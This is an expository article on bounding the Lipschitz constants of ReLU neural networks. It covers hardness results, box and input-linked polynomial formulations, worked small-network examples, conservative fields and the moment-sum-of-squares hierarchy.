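# Polynomial optimization and moment hierarchies for bounding the Lipschitz constants of neural networks

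## What is a network's Lipschitz constant, and why is it hard to compute?

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y, |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y. For a neural network, it measures how sharply the output can change when the input changes. One use is to guarantee robustness against adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small deliberate change pushes into the wrong class. If a classifier scores "cat" above "dog" by a margin of 3, and that margin has Lipschitz constant 2, then no change smaller than 1.5 can make "dog" score higher. The constant also matters for generative models whose training requires a limit on it (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*) and for testing whether a model treats similar people alike (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020, *Exactly Computing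 the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*).

No known efficient method computes L for every network, and complexity theory gives good reason to expect that nobody will find one. Some researchers therefore write the computation as a polynomial optimization problem (maximizing a polynomial under polynomial constraints) and replace it with easier problems whose answers are provably at least L.

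### Global, local, and in which norm

The definition above is global, since x and y range over all inputs. A local Lipschitz constant restricts both to a region, such as all images close to one photograph, and can be much smaller. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2), where ReLU(t) is the larger of t and 0, has two inputs and two neurons. In the region where x1 < −|x2|, both neurons output zero, so the local constant is 0, while the global constant is 2, as the table below confirms.

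The Lipschitz constant also depends on how distance is measured, and the choice can change it a great deal. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. The maximum norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate, which suits images where every pixel may shift a little. For example, let g(x) be the sum of d inputs. Raising every input by ε raises g by dε. This change has length ε in the maximum norm and √d·ε in the Euclidean norm, so the constants are d and √d respectively. For a 28-by-28 image, they are 784 and 28.

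A bound for one norm converts into a bound for the other. The Euclidean length of a change is at most √d times its maximum norm, so a Euclidean bound multiplied by √d holds for the maximum norm, though it is usually very loose. This matters when comparing methods, because LipSDP, a semidefinite method by Fazlyab and co-authors, bounds the Euclidean constant, while Jordan and Dimakis built their exact solver for the 1-norm and the maximum norm.

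### From pairs of inputs to gradients

The definition compares pairs of points, which are awkward to search over. By a standard result, L also equals the largest dual norm of the gradient at any single point. The dual norm of a vector a is the largest value of a·t over all vectors t whose length is at most 1 in the norm chosen for the inputs. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, because the best t sets each coordinate to +1 or −1 to match the sign of the corresponding entry of a. The dual of the 1-norm is the largest absolute entry.

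For a ReLU network f, the Lipschitz constant L equals the largest dual norm of the gradient. The proof is short, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives it in full. The network is piecewise linear, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, and f is affine with a constant gradient on each. In a region with gradient a, a short step in the direction t that maximizes a·t changes the output by the dual norm of a times the length of the step, so L is at least that dual norm. For the upper bound, the straight segment between any two points x and y crosses finitely many regions. On each piece of the segment, f changes by at most the largest dual norm times the length of the piece. The lengths add up to the distance from x to y, so L is at most the largest dual norm. This second half requires the segment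 to stay inside the domain, so for a local Lipschitz constant the domain should be convex, a condition that the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) attaches to the result.

The chain rule supplies the gradient. For a network with two hidden layers, f(x) = cᵀ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), it reads

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ c.

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, c is the vector of output weights, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries are the neurons' derivatives at x. A ReLU neuron has derivative 1 when its input is positive ("on") and 0 when its input is negative ("off"). Each further hidden layer adds one weight matrix and one diagonal matrix to the product. The biases b₁ and b₂ do not appear in the formula, but they affect which neurons are on.

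The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so software has to pick a value, and this can produce wrong gradients. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, and therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur for networks in general position, meaning roughly that the surfaces where neurons switch on or off do not coincide or meet in degenerate ways. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition.

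### A search over activation patterns

The list of which neurons are on and which are off at an input is its activation pattern. The gradient depends on x only through this list, so the search over infinitely many inputs shrinks to a search over finitely many patterns. In the two-neuron network the gradient is (δ1+δ2, δ1−δ2), where δ1 and δ2 are the two derivatives, and four patterns cover everything:

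| Pattern (δ1, δ2) | Inputs that produce it | Gradient | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x1 > \|x2\| | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | x2 > \|x1\| | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | x2 < −\|x1\| | (1, −1) | 2 |
| (0, 0) | x1 < −\|x2\| | (0, 0) | 0 |

The constant for the maximum norm is therefore 2. With n neurons there may be 2ⁿ on/off patterns, about 10³⁰ for a hundred neurons. A second difficulty is that some patterns occur at no input. In ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x−1), for example, the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off. That pattern would have slope −2, but the only slopes that occur are 0, 1 and −1. A search over all patterns gives a constant of 2, when the true value is 1. To avoid this error, the search has to check whether some input produces each pattern.

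### Cheap bounds from below and above

The easiest way to estimate the Lipschitz constant is to compute the gradient at many sampled inputs and keep the largest dual norm. This gives a lower bound, but the samples don't show how far it is below the true constant. In the two-neuron network, the gradient is zero on a quarter of the plane, and in a large network the steepest region may be so small that random samples never land in it.

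The classical upper bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. It relies on a rule stated by Luo and colleagues, that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. The ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so only the norms of the weight matrices remain. For the two-neuron network and the maximum norm, the first layer and the output layer each have norm 2, so the bound is 4, twice the true constant. The bound is loose because no single change of input makes both layers reach their factor of 2. The first layer does so when the input moves by (1, 1), which changes the first neuron's input by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged, but the output layer needs both neurons' outputs to change together.

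Scaman and Virmaux analyse the same loss for the Euclidean norm. The product is exact only if every activation layer maps the output direction that one weight matrix stretches most onto the input direction that the next stretches most. An activation layer acts as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, which can seldom do that. In an idealized case, with random directions and one dominant direction per matrix, they find that each activation layer reduces the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. With five weight matrices, and so four activation layers, the product is too high by a factor of about 100. They present this as the best improvement one can hope for; in real networks a finer analysis gains less.

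A safety guarantee requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a bound a hundred times too high guarantees almost nothing. Researchers therefore look for certified upper bounds close to the sampled lower bound, so that the two bounds confine the constant to a narrow range.

### What complexity theory rules out

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as logical satisfiability. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

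The results below depend on depth, which authors count differently. Scaman and Virmaux count weight matrices, as do Froese and colleagues, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, count hidden layers. Jordan and Dimakis attach no layer count to their hardness theorem. Counting hidden layers is safer, and the two-neuron network has one hidden layer.

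Scaman and Virmaux proved the first hardness result, that deciding whether L is at most a given number is NP-hard for one hidden ReLU layer and the Euclidean norm. Their proof reduces the problem of minimizing a concave quadratic function over a hypercube to this one. The two problems are related because, with a single output, the squared length of the gradient is a convex quadratic function of the neurons' derivatives, so its maximum is at a corner of the cube.

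That theorem concerns only exact computation. Jordan and Dimakis show that approximation is also hard for the 1-norm and the maximum norm. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that satisfiability has no sub-exponential algorithm, no polynomial-time method approximates the constant within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. Here d is the length of the network's description, not its input dimension, so the guaranteed approximation factor must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their proof uses the maximum independent set problem and allows networks that are not in general position. According to Froese and colleagues, it already applies to networks with two hidden layers.

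A stronger result is that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers within any multiplicative factor. This follows from *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, where Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network g with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. Feeding g's output into one more ReLU neuron gives a network with two hidden layers that computes ReLU(g(x)). If g is never positive, this function is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the function varies and its Lipschitz constant is positive. An approximation within any multiplicative factor would distinguish these cases, because it must be 0 when the true value is 0 and positive when the true value is positive. The argument works in every p-norm.

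The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues extends the hardness result for exact computation with one hidden layer from the Euclidean norm to all p-norms. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains a clique (a set of nodes all connected to each other) with one node of each colour. They turn the graph into a network that adds up T = k + k(k−1)/2 functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. A colour's function is zero except for a narrow spike at each node of that colour, and a pair's function is zero except for a narrow ridge for each edge between the two colours. All T functions can be positive together only at an input that encodes such a clique. The Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if the clique exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it does not. The relative gap is only 1/T², so this argument alone does not rule out a decent approximation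 for one hidden layer, though Froese and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Shenmaier that approximation is also hard for some of these networks.

Low input dimension helps only to a limited extent. Neurons in the first hidden layer switch along hyperplanes, and n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ cells. Each further hidden layer cuts every cell again, so h hidden layers of width n give at most about n^(hd) regions. Froese and colleagues show how to list them all in roughly that time, which is polynomial when depth and dimension are both fixed. But they also prove that the exponent has to grow with the dimension, again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that with unlimited depth, approximation within any factor is NP-hard even with one input variable.

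Li and colleagues show how complicated a function of one variable can be, though their construction gives a weaker bound. A "tent" function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Composing n tents yields a zigzag with 2ⁿ straight pieces, which a network can compute with only a few neurons per layer. In the construction, each piece stands for one true-or-false assignment to n logical variables, and the slope on that piece is 2^(n+1) times the number of clauses in a given formula that the assignment satisfies. The Lipschitz constant then gives the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a factor below 22/21 unless P = NP.

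The constant is easier to compute when all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, as in the two-neuron network. The network is then convex, and Froese and colleagues compute the constant for the 1-norm in polynomial time. For the maximum norm, their method's running time is about 2ᵈ times a polynomial, because it tries every sign vector t. Trained networks generally have both positive and negative weights after the first layer, so they fall outside this class.

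### Linear programs, semidefinite programs and relaxations

A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints. For example, an LP might maximize s1 + s2 where s1 and s2 lie between 0 and 1 and s1 + 2·s2 is at most 2. The maximum is 1.5, at s1 = 1 and s2 = 1/2. Adding half of the constraint s1 + 2·s2 ≤ 2 to half of s1 ≤ 1 gives s1 + s2 ≤ 1.5, which proves that no point does better. Every LP with a finite optimum has such a proof, and solvers find it along with the optimum.

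In a semidefinite program (SDP), the expression being optimized is still linear, but the unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (1, t) and (t, 1) has eigenvalues 1 + t and 1 − t, so t must lie between −1 and 1. If the diagonal entries are a and b instead of ones, the condition becomes t² ≤ ab with a and b nonnegative. The boundary of this region is curved, so no finite set of linear inequalities can describe it exactly.

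A relaxation replaces a hard maximization with an easier one over a larger set that contains the original. The maximum over the larger set cannot be smaller, so the easier problem gives a certified upper bound. If s1 and s2 in the linear program had to be exactly 0 or 1, like the derivatives of ReLU neurons, the best value would be 1. The linear program also allows fractions and gives the bound 1.5. Semidefinite relaxations apply the same idea to products of variables. Let x1, x2 and x3 each be +1 or −1, and maximize −(x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3). Two of the three numbers must agree, so the best value is 1. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a matrix entry. It still requires ones on the diagonal and nonnegative eigenvalues, but the entries no longer have to come from products. The matrix with −1/2 in every off-diagonal place meets these conditions and gives 1.5.

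Under mild conditions, solvers handle both kinds of program in polynomial time to any set accuracy. The hardness results therefore imply that, unless P = NP, no relaxation of polynomial size stays within a fixed factor of L on every network with two hidden layers. A relaxation may still be close or exact on a particular network.

Scaman and Virmaux first relax the problem by letting every neuron's derivative take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the input. The feasible set becomes a box with one dimension per neuron. They point out that the maximization is still hard, because even a small network has too many neurons for a purely combinatorial search. The objective is essentially a polynomial in the neurons' derivatives.

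## How does the Lipschitz constant become a polynomial optimization problem?

For two hidden layers the gradient is W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ c, and each of its entries is a sum of products of weights and derivatives. That is a polynomial in the derivatives. The dual norm is not a polynomial, because it contains absolute values or a square root. But for a gradient a it is itself the maximum of a·t over vectors t of length at most 1, so t can join the problem as a further set of variables, and the quantity to maximize becomes

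p = tᵀ W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ c.

The vector t is the test direction. The diagonal entries of D₁ and D₂ are now variables too, u for the first hidden layer and v for the second. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) call p the norm-gradient polynomial in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*. For fixed derivatives, the maximum of p over t is the dual norm of the gradient. Maximizing over t and the derivatives together therefore gives the largest dual norm over all derivatives the problem allows.

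The limit on the length of t is also polynomial. For the maximum norm, every coordinate must satisfy −1 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1, and for the Euclidean norm, the squares of the coordinates must add up to at most 1.

Multiplying p out gives one term for each path through the network, from an input through one neuron of each hidden layer to the output. The coefficient is the product of the weights along the path. The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2) has four paths and

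p = t1(u1+u2) + t2(u1−u2).

Grouping by neuron instead gives p = u1(t1+t2) + u2(t1−t2). If both brackets are positive, p is largest at u1 = u2 = 1, where it equals 2·t1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, p is at most |t1| + |t2|, which is also at most 2. So the maximum is 2, which is the true Lipschitz constant, while the product of the layer norms gives a bound of 4.

### The box formulation

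It remains to decide which derivatives to admit. Latorre and colleagues use the same box as Scaman and Virmaux, in which each derivative ranges freely between 0 and 1:

L ≤ max p(t, u, v) subject to 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 and ‖t‖ ≤ 1.

The inequality holds because the derivatives at any real input are one point of this box.

Latorre and colleagues derive the bound for differentiable activations whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as the softplus, log(1+eˣ), and the ELU, which equals the ReLU for positive inputs and smoothly approaches a constant for negative ones. Their theorem excludes the ReLU because it is not differentiable at zero. The bound still holds for ReLU networks, since the constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient over the linear regions, and the gradient in each region also corresponds to a point in the box.

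The drawback of this generality is that the bound depends only on the weights. ReLU, ELU and softplus networks with the same weights all get the same global bound, whatever their biases.

Allowing fractional derivatives such as 0.4, which a ReLU never has, does not raise the maximum of p. No term of p contains the same variable twice, so p is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. Moving a variable to at least one end of its range therefore cannot lower p. Doing this for each derivative in turn leads from any point of the box to an on/off pattern of zeros and ones where p is at least as large.

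The bound is loose when no input produces that pattern. For example, in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x−1), the first neuron is on for x > 0 and the second for x < −1. The slope is 1 in both regions and 0 between them, so the true constant is 1. The gradient is u1 + u2, because the two minus signs on the second path cancel. The box contains u1 = u2 = 1, so the bound is 2.

The same problem occurs with smooth activations. The network softplus(x) − softplus(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The two activation derivatives always sum to 1, but the box lets them vary independently, so the bound is again 2.

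### Narrowing the box for a local constant

When the inputs stay close to one point, many neurons cannot switch, and Latorre and colleagues use this to shrink the box. If the network's input lies within ε of a centre x̄ in the maximum norm, the input to a first-layer neuron differs from its value at x̄ by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. This gives an interval for each first-layer neuron's input, and from that an interval for its output. Repeating the step through the later layers takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once.

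The derivative of an ELU or a ReLU never decreases as the input grows, so over any input interval it lies between its values at the two ends. For an ELU neuron (in its usual form) whose input lies between −2 and −1, the derivative is between about 0.14 and 0.37. The change of variable s̃ = (s−l)/(u−l), for a derivative s with range l to u, then rescales each range back to [0, 1], so the same methods apply to the local problem.

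On the ball of radius 1 around (3, 0), both neurons of the two-neuron network receive inputs between 1 and 5, so both derivatives equal 1 and p is 2·t1, with maximum 2. On the ball of radius 1 around (−3, 0), both inputs lie between −5 and −1, so both derivatives and p are 0, and the bound is 0. Each bound equals the network's true Lipschitz constant on that ball.

But the intervals treat each neuron separately. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x−1) with x between −2 and 1, each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 1, so neither derivative is fixed and the bound is still 2. Narrowing the intervals helps most in small balls, where most neurons have a fixed derivative.

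### Tying the derivatives to the input

*Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) keeps the input as a variable and adds constraints that force each derivative to match that input. This works because the ReLU and its derivative are semialgebraic, meaning that polynomial equations and inequalities describe their graphs.

For the ReLU itself, y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

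y(y−x) = 0, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0.

The equation allows only y = 0 and y = x, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. Earlier work on verifying networks already used this description, and *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) still starts from the same linear inequalities and quadratic equations.

The description of the derivative is new in Chen and colleagues' paper:

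u(u−1) = 0 and (u−1/2)x ≥ 0.

The equation makes u either 0 or 1. If x is positive, the inequality requires u ≥ 1/2, so u = 1. If x is negative, it requires u ≤ 1/2, so u = 0. If x = 0, both values of u satisfy the inequality.

For a network with two hidden layers, the input-linked formulation maximizes the same polynomial p under the entrywise constraints below. The new variables are the input x and the first layer's output y.

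| Constraints | Effect |
|---|---|
| u(u−1) = 0, (u−1/2)(W₁x+b₁) ≥ 0 | u holds the first layer's derivatives at x |
| y(y−W₁x−b₁) = 0, y ≥ 0, y ≥ W₁x+b₁ | y is the first layer's output |
| v(v−1) = 0, (v−1/2)(W₂y+b₂) ≥ 0 | v holds the second layer's derivatives |
| t² ≤ 1 | t has maximum norm at most 1 |
| (x−x̄+ε)(x−x̄−ε) ≤ 0 | x lies within ε of the centre x̄ |

The biases now affect the maximum. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x−1), u1 = 1 requires x ≥ 0 and u2 = 1 requires x ≤ −1. No x satisfies both, so the maximum of t(u1+u2) drops from 2 to 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

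Latorre and colleagues replace the derivative with a variable u between 0 and 1, while Chen and colleagues treat it exactly and present this as their advantage. In the polynomial problem, the whole gain comes from the inequality (u−1/2)x ≥ 0, which links the derivative to the input. Adding only u(u−1) = 0 to the box would not change the answer, because the maximum over the box already occurs at zeros and ones.

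For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the size of the trained digit classifier in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the box problem has 784 + 500 = 1,284 variables, and the link adds another 784 for the input. The method also can't handle the ELU and the softplus, because no finite set of polynomial constraints describes their exponentials. Chen and colleagues point out that one could still use the box constraints for such activations, but the bound would be coarser.

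The linked problem has to search over inputs. To estimate the global constant, Chen and colleagues search only the ball of radius 10 around the origin, for numerical reasons, so their result is strictly a local bound on that ball. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x−20) is off throughout the ball, so the problem gives 0, although the global constant is 1. The box formulation avoids this gap because it does not involve the input.

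### When a neuron's input is exactly zero

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. At every x other than 0, one neuron is on and the other is off, so u1 + u2 = 1. At x = 0, both inequalities reduce to 0 ≥ 0, so the linked problem allows u1 = u2 = 1 and its maximum is 2.

The linked problem can overestimate the Lipschitz constant by more than a factor of 2. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But its gradient formula is u1 − u2, and at x = 0 the linked problem allows u1 = 1 with u2 = 0, which gives a bound of 1.

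| Network | True constant | Product of layer norms | Box | Input-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x−1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x−1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No choice of polynomials would remove the ambiguity. Sets defined by polynomial equations and non-strict inequalities are closed, so they contain their limit points. As x approaches zero, the pairs (x, 1) with x positive approach (0, 1), and the pairs (x, 0) with x negative approach (0, 0). Any such description of the derivative must therefore allow both values at zero.

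Spurious combinations matter only if they produce gradients that occur nowhere near the point. In the two-neuron network, both derivatives are free at the origin, but this does no harm because all four patterns occur in the surrounding quarter-planes. Jordan and Dimakis introduced a condition for their exact solver, called general position, that rules out the harmful case. For each neuron, take the set of network inputs at which the neuron's own input is zero. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every group of k neurons, the points common to their k sets form a finite union of polytopes of dimension d − k. With one input, this means that each neuron switches at isolated points and no two switch at the same one. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x−1) meets the condition because its neurons switch at 0 and −1, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) does not, because both of its neurons switch at 0.

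Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for a network in general position, the chain rule with any choice of slopes at zero returns only elements of the generalized Jacobian, the set obtained by taking limits of true gradients at nearby points and averaging them. No such element has a larger dual norm than the nearby gradients, so the linked problem gives the true constant. General position is sufficient but not necessary. For example, applying a third ReLU to the two-neuron network's output leaves the function unchanged, since the output is never negative. The new network is not in general position, because the third neuron's input is zero on a quarter of the plane, but the linked problem still gives 2.

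For local constants, the region must also be open, as Jordan and Dimakis assume. On the closed interval from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is constant and has Lipschitz constant 0, but the linked problem gives 1 because it allows u = 1 at the endpoint x = 0. Chen and colleagues constrain x to a closed ball, so a neuron that switches exactly on the boundary can inflate their local value.

A small shift in one bias fixes the bad example, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x−δ) gives 1 for every positive δ. (In practice δ must exceed the solver's numerical tolerance, because a solver that accepts slightly violated constraints treats a tiny input as zero.) But almost every network is in general position only if the biases can vary along with the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, every neuron's input is zero at the origin, so all the links vanish there and every 0/1 pattern becomes admissible. On any region that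 contains the origin, the linked problem then has the same maximum as the box. The networks that Latorre and colleagues define have no biases, so the linked formulation cannot improve the global bound for a ReLU network of that form. Chen and colleagues draw random biases for their random test networks, which avoids the problem.

The word "exact" has caused some confusion. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen et al., 2020) uses the phrase "exact formulation", which Magron and Wang repeat in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022). Both works correctly apply it to the generalized derivative of a single ReLU. One of the 2020 paper's NeurIPS referees wrote that the problem's value "exactly equals" the network's Lipschitz constant, but the network that computes x is a counterexample. The paper proves the weaker result that, on a convex region, the maximum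 is a valid Lipschitz bound.

### Why the bound holds even with wrong gradients

A bound on the Lipschitz constant can be too high and still be useful, but it must not be too low, so Chen and colleagues have to show that spurious gradients at the kinks can only raise it. They rely on the theory of conservative fields, a generalization of the gradient from Bolte and Pauwels's *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (2019).

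A field D assigns to each input x a set D(x) of candidate gradients. The sets must be nonempty and compact, and limits of candidates must be candidates at the limit point. Bolte and Pauwels call D conservative if, around every closed loop, the integral of the largest value of g·(velocity) over the candidates g is zero. They prove an equivalent form that is easier to use. D is conservative for f exactly when, along every absolutely continuous curve x(s) (one that its velocity determines by integration),

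d/ds f(x(s)) = g·x′(s) for every candidate g in D(x(s)),

at almost every moment s.

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows how a field with wrong entries can satisfy this. The network equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the field's candidates are {1} for x ≠ 0 and {0, 1, 2} at x = 0. When a curve crosses zero, the wrong candidates affect only a negligible set of times. While a curve rests at zero, its velocity is 0, so all three candidates give the correct rate of change, which is 0. The field is therefore conservative.

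The proof for a whole network starts from the Clarke subdifferential of the ReLU, which is {0} for negative inputs, {1} for positive inputs and [0,1] at zero. This is a conservative field for the ReLU. Chen and colleagues use only the values 0 and 1 at zero, and their smaller field is still conservative because it has the same closure properties. Combining conservative fields through the chain rule gives another conservative field, so the set of gradients that the linked problem admits is a conservative field for the network. The chain rule generally fails for Clarke subdifferentials, as *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) also notes. For example, the function x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has subdifferential {1} at 0, but applying the chain rule to the two ReLUs also gives 2.

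The rest repeats the earlier argument along the straight segment between two inputs x and y, with the candidates in place of the true gradients. In a convex region it gives

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ (largest dual norm of a candidate) × ‖y − x‖,

which is the claim. Choosing wrong values at the kinks can enlarge the first factor, but the inequality survives.

Agreement with the true gradient almost everywhere is not enough, in general, to replace this machinery. Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field agrees with the true gradient except on a set of measure zero, and during the review of the paper, the area chair suggested a shorter argument based on this fact. Chen and colleagues believe that the argument works for ReLU networks, whose kinks each depend on one number, but show with an example that it fails in general. Let F(x) = (x, x) and G(y1, y2) = max(y1, y2), so that G(F(x)) = x. Suppose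 G is assigned its true gradient wherever y1 ≠ y2 and the value (0, 0) on the diagonal y1 = y2, which has measure zero in the plane. Since F sends every input to the diagonal, the chain rule returns 0 everywhere, which gives a "bound" of 0 for a function of slope 1.

Conservativity rules out this choice, because G grows at rate 1 along the diagonal curve (s, s), while (0, 0) would give a rate of 0 throughout. The same problem can arise with max pooling, a common layer that takes the largest of several neurons' outputs, so extending the polynomial formulation to it requires choosing the values at ties carefully.

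### Depth, degree and the quadratic form

Each term of p contains one coordinate of t and one derivative from each hidden layer, so a network with m hidden layers has a norm-gradient polynomial of degree m + 1. The two-neuron network has degree 2. The number of terms grows with the number of paths through the network. Latorre and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, which has 784 × 300 × 100, or about 23.5 million, paths before they remove any connections.

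Quadratic problems have well-developed relaxations, so it helps to lower the degree to 2, and extra variables make this possible. Wherever the product uv of two derivatives occurs, introduce a new variable s with the constraint s = uv. The cubic term t·u·v becomes t·s. For the two-neuron network followed by a third ReLU with derivative v,

p = t1(u1+u2)v + t2(u1−u2)v.

Substituting s1 = u1v and s2 = u2v turns the objective into t1(s1+s2) + t2(s1−s2), which is quadratic, as are the two new constraints. The problem is equivalent to the original, so its maximum is still 2. The other constraints of the linked formulation already have degree 2, so the result is a quadratically constrained quadratic problem. For two hidden layers, Latorre and colleagues describe this step with the box constraints, and Chen and colleagues describe it with the linked constraints.

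Removing the cubic terms requires one new variable for each pair of neurons in the two layers. Two layers of 100 neurons each would need 10,000 new variables, and Chen and colleagues judge that no semidefinite solver can handle matrices of that size. They instead keep the cubic terms and use a workaround within the relaxation.

Jordan and Dimakis compute the gradient layer by layer from the output backwards, as software does, and the same recursion yields a smaller quadratic problem. For two hidden layers, let r = D₁W₂ᵀD₂c, where W₂ᵀD₂c is linear in v. Then p becomes tᵀW₁ᵀr, and defining r takes one new variable and one quadratic constraint for each neuron of the first layer, 100 instead of 10,000. The maximum is unchanged, but relaxations of the two versions need not be equally tight, because the larger one has a separate variable for every product of derivatives and so allows more constraints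 on those products.

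## How does the moment and sum-of-squares hierarchy bound a polynomial problem?

A number λ is an upper bound on a polynomial p over a set S exactly when λ − p is nonnegative at every point of S. The maximum of p is the smallest such λ. Finding it is a problem with one unknown and a linear objective, but it has a constraint for every point of S, and S may be infinite. In 2001, Jean-Bernard Lasserre published a method that replaces all these constraints with one algebraic identity. The search for this identity uses semidefinite programs of increasing size, which form the moment-SOS (sum-of-squares) hierarchy.

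### Proving a bound with squares

A sum of squares is never negative, and its product with a polynomial g is nonnegative wherever g is. Suppose S is the set where g₁, …, gₘ are all nonnegative, and suppose that

λ − p = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ,

where every σ is a sum of squares of polynomials. Each term on the right is nonnegative on S, so p is at most λ there. An identity of this kind is a positivity certificate. An equality constraint h = 0 contributes a term τh, and τ may be any polynomial because h is zero on S.

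Chen and colleagues illustrate the method by minimizing x1x2 over the unit disk. Changing the sign of x1 turns this into maximizing x1x2, and the identity

½ − x1x2 = ½(x1 − x2)² + ½(1 − x1² − x2²)

proves that the maximum is at most ½. The point x1 = x2 = 1/√2 reaches this value, so the bound is exact.

A semidefinite program can find such an identity because a polynomial q of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when q = vᵀGv, where v lists all monomials of degree at most d and G is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue. Such a G is a sum of matrices wwᵀ, each of which contributes the square (wᵀv)².

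For the disk, v = (1, x1, x2) and the program looks for a matrix G and a number σ ≥ 0 with λ − x1x2 = vᵀGv + σ(1 − x1² − x2²). Matching coefficients gives these conditions:

- The constant term requires G₀₀ + σ = λ.
- The terms x1 and x2 require G₀₁ = G₀₂ = 0.
- The squares require G₁₁ = G₂₂ = σ.
- The product x1x2 requires G₁₂ = −½.

All of them are linear in the unknowns. The eigenvalue condition adds G₀₀ ≥ 0 and ¼ ≤ σ², so σ and λ are both at least ½. The smallest possible λ is therefore ½, which gives the identity above.

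Short identities do not always reach the true maximum. Magron and Wang bound x1x2 from below on the square where both variables lie between 0 and 1, using the constraints x1 − x1² ≥ 0 and x2 − x2² ≥ 0. The minimum is 0, but the identity

x1x2 + ⅛ = ½(x1 + x2 − ½)² + ½(x1 − x1²) + ½(x2 − x2²)

proves only that x1x2 is at least −⅛. Identities of higher degree come as close to 0 as desired.

The way the constraints are written also matters. The linear constraints x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 describe the same square, but with them no identity of degree 2 proves a bound. The multipliers of linear constraints must be constants at this degree, so σ₀ alone must supply the term x1x2. Any sum of squares that contains x1x2 also contains x1² and x2², and no other term can cancel those. For this reason the earlier formulations write −1 ≤ t ≤ 1 as t² ≤ 1.

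### Putinar's theorem

Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so it is not obvious that enough certificates exist. Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that every polynomial strictly positive on S has a certificate of the form above if the Archimedean condition holds. This condition requires that, for some number N, the polynomial N − (x1² + … + xₙ²) has such a certificate. It is slightly stronger than boundedness because it requires an algebraic proof that S lies in a ball.

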